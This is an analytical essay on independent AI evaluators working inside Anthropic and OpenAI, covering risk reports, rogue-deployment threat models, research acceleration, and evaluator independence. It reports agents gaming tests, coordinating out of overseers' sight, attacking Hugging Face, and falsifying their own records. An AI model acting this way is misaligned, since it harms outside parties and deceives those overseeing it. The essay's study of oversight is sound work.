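A model could cause serious harm without anyone misusing it, for example by secretly undermining safety research its developer had asked it to do. Anthropic calls this sabotage risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 carried a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. The report was practice for ones that Anthropic's safety framework might later require. Anthropic also published two reviews of it, one by two other Anthropic researchers and one by METR.

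Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other materials with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could compare the full argument with the version the public would read. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

METR reviewed a case that Anthropic had built. Anthropic had chosen which dangers to discuss and what evidence to offer for each. A reviewer in that position can point out a weak step but may not notice that an entire danger is missing. Anthropic also argued that its conclusion would hold for future models within certain limits, but METR could not yet examine those models.

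Anthropic's reports also changed while METR was reviewing them. METR reviewed two versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, although more analysis would have improved it in places. METR tied each opinion to a dated version, explained how its two reviews differed, and promised another review if changes in the public version affected its views. Without these steps, a company could revise its argument after a review and still cite the reviewer's approval.

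That spring, METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument about models that automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cited earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic used. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR's willingness to criticise this argument makes its agreement with the earlier one more credible. But Anthropic's argument covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and the company already had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview.

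### Assessing four companies instead of one model

METR (2025) planned to assess the overall risk of losing control of AI at each company, rather than judge a company by a single model, and then combine the results into a report on the industry.

METR published the first such report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. They also gave it non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing. According to Wiblin, the METR researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led the work.

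METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence under three headings:

- Means: what harmful actions could the agents take?
- Motive: might they attempt such actions?
- Opportunity: could an attempt succeed, given the company's safeguards?

An agent needs means, motive and opportunity to cause harm, so good monitoring can make up for some doubt about a model's motives. Evaluators can learn a lot about means, and something about motive, by testing a model. Opportunity depends on conditions inside the company, such as which systems the agents can reach and whether anyone would notice if they misused them.

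METR drew its evidence from its own tests of internal and public models, information from the companies, and published research. It also used a separate exercise in which testers worked inside Anthropic and tried to defeat the company's safeguards. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* counts 44 incidents in the report in which agents cheated or overstepped their instructions. These incidents show that agents will break rules to finish a task, but they are weaker evidence that an agent would want to escape human control, which is a much more ambitious aim.

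METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It did not think they could make one robust enough to survive determined efforts to find it and shut it down, but it expected this to change substantially within months. Wiblin's summary omits "plausibly" and says that the models have the means, motive and opportunity at all four companies. METR had not claimed that any agent had tried to start a rogue deployment.

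#### What the companies could keep out

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts it could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor corrections and additions. It considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements, in which it submitted some reports to companies for approval.

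A company could leave METR's project silently at any time before it approved its information for publication, so readers know that four companies stayed but not whether any others withdrew. If companies with worse results were more likely to leave, the report would make the industry look safer than it was. That possibility weakens the reassuring half of the conclusion, at least when applied beyond the four companies, but not METR's warning that small rogue deployments were plausible, because a missing company could only have added to the evidence for that warning.

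The companies could also remove or anonymise details about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing facts were highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without METR saying so.

METR was unusually open about how its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected the project's design and smaller decisions along the way. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it pushed back on redactions only if they seemed fairly important. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't use the report to learn which of the four companies was safest, and the absence of criticism of a particular company isn't evidence in its favor.

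### Measuring how fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic to investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. If each model helps to build the next, outsiders have less time to assess one model before a better one replaces it.

METR's team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to the Bot Mutiny blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mainly to analyse data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased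 models. It worked from records of their scores. It also learned when most employees could first use each model, which let it place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

#### Where the estimate comes from

METR compared how fast models' scores rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. The last column of the table converts each rate into months of progress at the earlier pace.

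| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Earlier progress now made in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 months (18 to 34) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 17 months |
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising | 24 months, with 16 or 36 unsurprising |

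The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the effect of which models are included or of assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that most alternative assumptions fitted the data about as well as the main one, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to what the index can show.

METR offers two explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the apparent acceleration a measurement error. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so including them would make Anthropic's progress look slower than it is. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the later increase look larger.

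Unreleased models helped METR judge whether the pace of AI progress had changed lastingly or progress had jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one large leap, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. That argument became harder to believe once METR added the newer internal models. Mowshowitz puts the estimate at about 1.7 without them and 1.9 with them.

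All these figures concern well-specified tasks, which a computer or person can mark fairly easily. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR itself considers the link between benchmark gains and wider real-world ability uncertain.

#### How much of the increase is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. Its interviews gave mixed evidence. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now tried many more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

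Staff also estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An experiment that takes minutes to write may still need a long training run, and running ten times as many experiments may not teach a company ten times as much.

The 80% estimate matters because "twice as fast" can mean twice the old rate or twice what the rate would be now without AI. Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would still have risen to 1.2 times its old rate, so AI makes today's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). A company could then truthfully say that its progress had doubled but that AI had not yet doubled it.

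#### What Anthropic had told the public

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day as before 2025, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used the public figure to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good as the old, and others at METR disagreed with the conclusion. Even if the estimate was right, it could not show how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

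In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its models were reaching the limit of what its most concrete tests could measure.

METR had also read the private version of the August report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

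The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false. But the company's safety framework treats a doubling as a threshold, and a reader could not have known how close Anthropic believed it was to that threshold. Only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed this out.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that by early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

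Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met the framework's threshold, which requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with the increase plausibly due to AI. Cotra works at METR but was not part of this assessment and did not see the unredacted report. METR's comparison period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, and if so, a doubling since then would not necessarily meet the threshold. Anthropic may well have crossed it, but the public figures are too uncertain to be sure.

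#### What the redactions mean for readers

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say which kinds of evidence were missing, including important intermediate measures, estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

Readers can therefore check some parts of the assessment much better than others. They can see the benchmark estimates and how far they vary. On their own, these estimates are compatible with almost no acceleration or with progress nearly three times as fast, so METR's judgement that progress is probably about twice as fast depends partly on evidence that readers can't see. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also highlights that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration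 over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take that finding largely on trust.

Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them, so publishing it would not necessarily persuade a sceptic.

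Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the information is also commercially valuable, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more for a given passage. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A second team with the same access could check it without making the evidence public.

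Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the assessment can't confirm anything Anthropic says about that division.

METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticised them anyway and published its objection to the August wording. But its main conclusion was not hard for Anthropic to accept. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and Amodei had been warning about the same trend since September. The project is therefore only a limited test of whether METR could publish something the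 company strongly disputed.

### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had started. The agents had begun to cooperate without permission, though the incident was not quite the rogue deployment METR had described in May.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The first visit, at the end of July, was meant to be the only one, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data.

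OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had received, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they cooperated and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed.

#### What the investigators could establish

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way, a flaw that the test's creators estimate affects 30–40% of the targets. These agents looked for ways to cheat and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but thought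 it would help the group.

The investigators could say so much about the agents' motives because they had the raw chains of thought. Network records from Hugging Face would have shown what the agents did, but someone relying on those records alone might have assumed the agents wanted to steal the answers.

The two extra visits made the findings much more reliable. The investigators started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They ended with about 1,300, chosen mainly by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test how complete this collection was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

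More time also let them correct mistakes. They had taken one recurring term for a stage in a joint project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. If the work had ended after two days as planned, they would probably have misunderstood part of how the agents organised themselves.

#### What they could not establish

According to The Decoder, METR had called for investigators of such incidents to have several kinds of access. At OpenAI it received only some of them.

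| What METR wanted for incident investigations | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the agents, but not to the internal model behind the other 95% |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
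| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the effects of training were outside the agreed scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None, for the same reason |

OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the main model after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from repeating the situation to see how often the model would attack, or whether it would still attack if its tasks were possible. They could describe what had happened and what the agents wrote about their reasons, but could not show what in the model's training had made it behave this way.

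METR's investigation also did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, over which California sued in November. It covered events only up to 13 July, although OpenAI reported that agents later compromised parts of its own systems.

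Some of the evidence was unreliable because the agents had tried to tamper with their own records. At least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsifications that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators may have missed more skilful ones. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board records in any important way, but couldn't rule it out.

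The investigators also had far too much material to read. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, so its summaries may have been too favorable to them. METR could not be sure that the model was not lying. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, so the investigators were relying partly on a model whose conduct they were investigating. Repeating some of the analysis with another developer's model would have reduced that problem, provided OpenAI had allowed that model to read the transcripts.

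OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed the public report to quote the agents' reasoning directly in only 30 places, whereas METR's private report had more than 100 quotations. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR says it knows of no other missing information that was important to its conclusions.

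As in the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR admits that concern for its relationship with the company influenced some of its decisions. It worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators after a serious incident. A public body with the power to demand evidence would not need to weigh that risk.

### What a test of a finished model would have missed

The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so an outsider who tested only OpenAI's public products would not have encountered it. The same is true of the unreleased models that made Anthropic's acceleration look lasting.

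Most tests also give one agent one task and record whether it succeeds. METR believes that the agents at OpenAI achieved things together that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone, partly because some agents sacrificed their own tasks to gather information for the others. Testing each agent separately would have underestimated what the group could do.

Testing a model also reveals little about the people and systems around it. Tests can't show that a company's private estimate was closer to a danger threshold than its public statement suggested, or whether the company would catch an agent that misbehaved. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI investigating whether it would catch such an agent, and found weaknesses in how the company had been monitoring its internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has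 fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

Tests of finished models are much easier to repeat, though. AISI could put GPT-6 Astra and two older models through the same simulated situations and compare how often each attacked. METR could not do anything similar with OpenAI's internal model, and nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate METR's overall estimate from the full evidence. Another team can find a mistake in a test of a public model, but a mistake in an assessment based on confidential records may go unnoticed unless the company points it out. The company has little reason to do so when the mistake favours it.

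Evaluators can use what they learn inside companies to design better tests. Based on the Hugging Face investigation, they could include some impossible tasks and let agents come across other agents. Both are easy to arrange in a simulation. Another team could then run the same test on any new model before its release.

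## Contracts, money and the independence of evaluators

METR could publish its conclusions about Anthropic but not most of the evidence, because it had agreed beforehand that Anthropic could remove anything non-public. Every assessment inside a company is governed by a similar agreement, which sets what the evaluators see, whom they can question and how much they can publish. Several evaluators published their terms in autumn 2026, so readers can compare them with what the companies had promised a few weeks earlier.

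### The September promises

Under Amodei's pledge of 12 September, embedded evaluators would check whether a company followed its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and their training. Amodei considered this the key step towards verifying any promise to slow down. Altman's matching pledge used the phrase "employee level" access, NPR reported. Within a week, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had also supported admitting outside evaluators, according to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September.

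The White House Accord was less demanding, because a company could satisfy it without giving anyone employee-like access. Mowshowitz points out that in November OpenAI presented its pilots as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. He finds it plausible that the pilots fulfill the Accord and welcomes them as voluntary, but concludes that they do not meet the pledge.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

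Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to the September promises. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace, and Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) adds that the employees can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

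OpenAI's pilots are narrower. Transluce states plainly that its access is not comparable to that of an employee.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and length | Six people; Amodei pledged ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risk assessments, including the speed-up of AI research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
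| Access | Close to that of the company's risk staff | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | Apollo generally asks clients for a market rate | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| What the company can remove | Any non-public information, in METR's November reports | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
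| What the evaluator can reveal about limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether the limits affected its conclusions |

METR and Goodfire have their own agreements with OpenAI. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding success at tasks). METR sets its own priorities within that run, but the first phase doesn't cover other runs. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. It may well make the models safer, but its main audience is OpenAI.

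None of the four pilots, as OpenAI announced them, gives evaluators Amodei's first job of checking whether the company keeps its commitments.

OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to vet people before letting them into its systems, but OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a known critic. The terms Transluce has published don't require OpenAI to explain a rejection.

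The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was also one that OpenAI never meant to release. If Transluce found something similar, the public would not learn of it from the report. The full version would go to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI's safety work on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions above the managers it works with, to OpenAI's executives and the committee, but OpenAI and its foundation make the final decision.

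Evaluators can also get less access than they need. In September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's, but two months later it accepted a pilot with restricted access. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the work. The limits might prevent Apollo from determining definitively whether models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions.

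### The right to explain what is missing

All three evaluators in the table can tell readers something about the restrictions on their work. Suppose an evaluator relies on ten pieces of evidence, six reassuring and four worrying, and the company removes the worrying ones before publication. Readers who see only the other six will think all the evidence was reassuring. If the evaluator can say that its conclusion also depended on four items the company removed, readers will know to be careful. If it can explain that those items made it more worried, they will also know that the published evidence is too reassuring.

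The agreements differ on what evaluators can say about redactions. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which may be more useful. In practice, METR gave more than a yes or no, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

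Transluce also has the right to report, and will report, what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and what difference this made. This makes refusing a request less attractive to OpenAI, because readers will see the refusal. The right is of little help when evaluators don't know something exists and so never ask for it, which is one reason to prefer broad access over a long list of permitted requests.

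### Employees and confidentiality

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is sensible because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, and a formal statement makes the company responsible for the accuracy of the information. But it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of something true and embarrassing. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions. It can also treat the conversation as a lead and look for the same fact in the records.

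The rule only helps if employees speak freely, and many may be reluctant to do so after OpenAI dismissed safety researchers in early autumn following alleged disclosures to METR. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers and so has a clear position in the dispute, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals exposed the dangers of self-policing.

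A company needs to enforce confidentiality and can't let each employee decide which secrets to share. But telling a secret to an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement is different from telling a newspaper or a rival. If employees risk their jobs by telling an evaluator about a danger that managers have left out, the evaluator will mostly hear the managers' account. An agreement could prevent much of this conflict by stating what employees may tell evaluators without asking first. Attestation settles only what the evaluator may publish afterwards. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers found the pilots' conditions unacceptable.

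METR has strict rules for keeping companies' secrets. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers testing it can see its outputs. Even confirming that METR lacks access to a model counts as a slip, because it helps people guess which models METR does have. Employees must not make sweeping remarks about a company based on non-public information, except in official communication.

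These rules give companies a reason to trust METR with more. But they also prevent the public from inferring anything from METR's silence about a company, and leave fewer colleagues able to spot a mistake in a confidential evaluation. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit, and that in May attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by accident. METR believes no sensitive information was obtained.

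### The evaluators' own standards

The AI Evaluator Forum published its standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* describes it as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. METR used it for the May report on four companies, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so it will be filling in a checklist it helped create. The checklist is still useful because it lets readers see the terms in a consistent form and judge them.

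Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 makes evaluators appear independent when they are not. It has other gaps besides those on employment and job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they assess, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It also allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An organisation could therefore complete the checklist honestly and still have a conflict of interest that most readers would want to know about.

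The September open letter is more demanding. More than 100 people had signed it when it appeared, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and the number later passed 200. Some signatories work for Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which would all gain from a larger role for evaluators. They set out five minimum conditions:

- Evaluators control what they write and disclose their conflicts of interest. They have no other significant business with the company and take no reward that depends on their findings.
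- Companies take in several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, access and terms, and can speak to the board directly. Companies have limited time to request redactions, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on funding even if they publish some.
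- Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

OpenAI does well on the second condition, with four organisations in its first phase, and Transluce's direct route to the Safety and Security Committee fits the third. Both companies fall short on redactions because they can remove non-public information in general, whereas the letter's signatories would allow redactions only to protect a few specified interests. Only Anthropic comes close to the fifth condition, though it could refuse individual requests from METR during the research assessment. The fourth condition, protection against retaliation, is the hardest for a voluntary arrangement to satisfy because a company can punish an evaluator by not inviting it back. Transluce's published terms contain no such protection.

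### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Writing four days after Amodei's pledge, Gyges objects mainly to the comparison with bank supervisors. A bank supervisor works for the government, has legal powers, and stays whether or not the bank likes it, whereas Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Gyges also accuses Amodei of lying to sabotage regulation, but the essay's evidence doesn't establish this.

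Amodei's comparison fits where the evaluators sit and what they see, but not their authority over the company. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR itself denied having claimed to audit anything or to provide meaningful oversight. In September, METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, warned that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains that companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public, because a field cannot develop safety standards from private judgement.

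An evaluator without authority can still inform people who have it, if they can trust what it publishes. Gyges's other objections, about money, friendships and staff numbers, concern whether that trust is justified.

### Donations

METR relies mainly on donations. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office.

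Gyges traces a less direct connection between METR and Anthropic. METR's recent funding included $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had received money from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

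The size of the grant suggests that it gives the donors limited leverage. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026, so METR could probably survive the loss of $10 million. However, donors can influence a field without giving orders. If most of the money comes from people with similar views about AI, organisations that share those views will grow and others won't. Publishing donors' names helps, but it doesn't show how many AI shares they own. Evaluators could ask large donors about those holdings and publish the answers.

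### Free computing credits

METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts what it calls "significant free tokens". Gyges objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, and that METR's allowance is worth millions of dollars. The six-day investigation at OpenAI alone used about $400,000 of free access.

Some free use is hard to avoid. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, and if the company charged for an investigation it had invited, the evaluator's donors would bear the cost. The stronger objection is that METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering. Anthropic's own criteria require that evaluators not depend on the company financially or operationally. An organisation that uses a company's models for everyday work could face higher bills or slower research if the company withdrew them. METR could reduce this dependence by accepting free tokens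 only to assess the company that supplies them and paying for general use, which it can probably afford with $71 million in new commitments.

### Commercial work for the same company

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes the opposite approach, arguing that evaluators deserve fair pay but setting conditions on it. Apollo accepts no fee that depends on the result and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation stays out of its evaluation.

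An openly agreed fee may create less obligation than free favours of uncertain value, but the client still decides whether to hire the evaluator again. Auditors in other industries have long worked under the same pressure. Apollo also became a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose, and offers a monitoring product called Watcher. If Apollo assessed a developer's monitoring and also sold Watcher to that developer, the fee rules alone would not remove the conflict of interest.

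Past collaboration can create a conflict of interest even when no money is involved. Apollo has already worked with OpenAI to stress-test OpenAI's anti-scheming training, and in its pilot it is now assessing whether OpenAI's training rewards subversion. Its experience should help it find problems, but it may be less inclined to look for flaws in methods it has already examined. A second team could repeat the assessment of those methods.

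Much more money was at stake for Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could do more good on its own. The refusal is some evidence of independence, although it may still be awkward for Goodfire to report impartially on a possible buyer. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, advises large businesses on using AI and so may also want to stay on good terms with AI companies. The open letter's ban on other significant business would force such firms to choose between that business and evaluation.

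### Friends and shared offices

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR's acknowledgement understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and so might an accountant whose boss had done so. Gyges believes that standard would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

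People who share an office and friends may find it hard to accuse each other of carelessness, and they are likely to share blind spots.

METR's policy is to reduce such conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. Having a colleague review the work, as METR did for the team member with a job offer from Anthropic, can deal with one person's conflict, but not with ties shared by much of an organisation. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. This would cost little compared with the assessments, and readers would not have to rely on METR's own account of its friendships.

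### Political distrust

Evaluators connected to effective altruism face two kinds of suspicion. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI a serious threat to humanity. METR's supporters include funds with roots in the movement, such as Longview Philanthropy. A politician who thinks the movement exaggerates AI risk can dismiss an alarming report as lobbying. Critics such as Gyges instead fear that the same network makes evaluators too gentle with Anthropic.

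In November, METR supported one part of Anthropic's account of its risks and challenged another, so METR's findings don't fit either suspicion neatly. This mixed record doesn't prove that METR is unbiased, but it makes the findings harder to predict from the politics of the people who produced them.

The more general remedy is to include evaluators with different expectations. If a team that worries about AI takeover and a team that considers it far-fetched examine the same evidence and agree, their conclusion will be harder for either side to dismiss. The open letter's second condition would have companies encourage evaluators to publish disagreements between them. This remedy would work best if somebody other than the company chose the teams.

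### Too few qualified people

Gyges also doubts that METR has enough staff, since it has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. METR lists 27 technical staff apart from its leadership. A team of six at each of the four companies in its May report would take up 24 of them, leaving three to develop new tests or investigate an incident. An evaluator can sample records and concentrate on the largest risks, so it doesn't need as many people as the company it evaluates, but it can't claim to know everything that happens there.

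The shortage makes several other problems worse. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a shared mistake could affect conclusions about both. Ryan Greenblatt took part in the Hugging Face investigation from Redwood Research and now appears on METR's staff list, so separate organisations may draw on the same people. Strict rules about past employment would exclude many people who understand how a frontier developer works. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods among its protocols, which reduce conflicts of interest but shrink the pool further.

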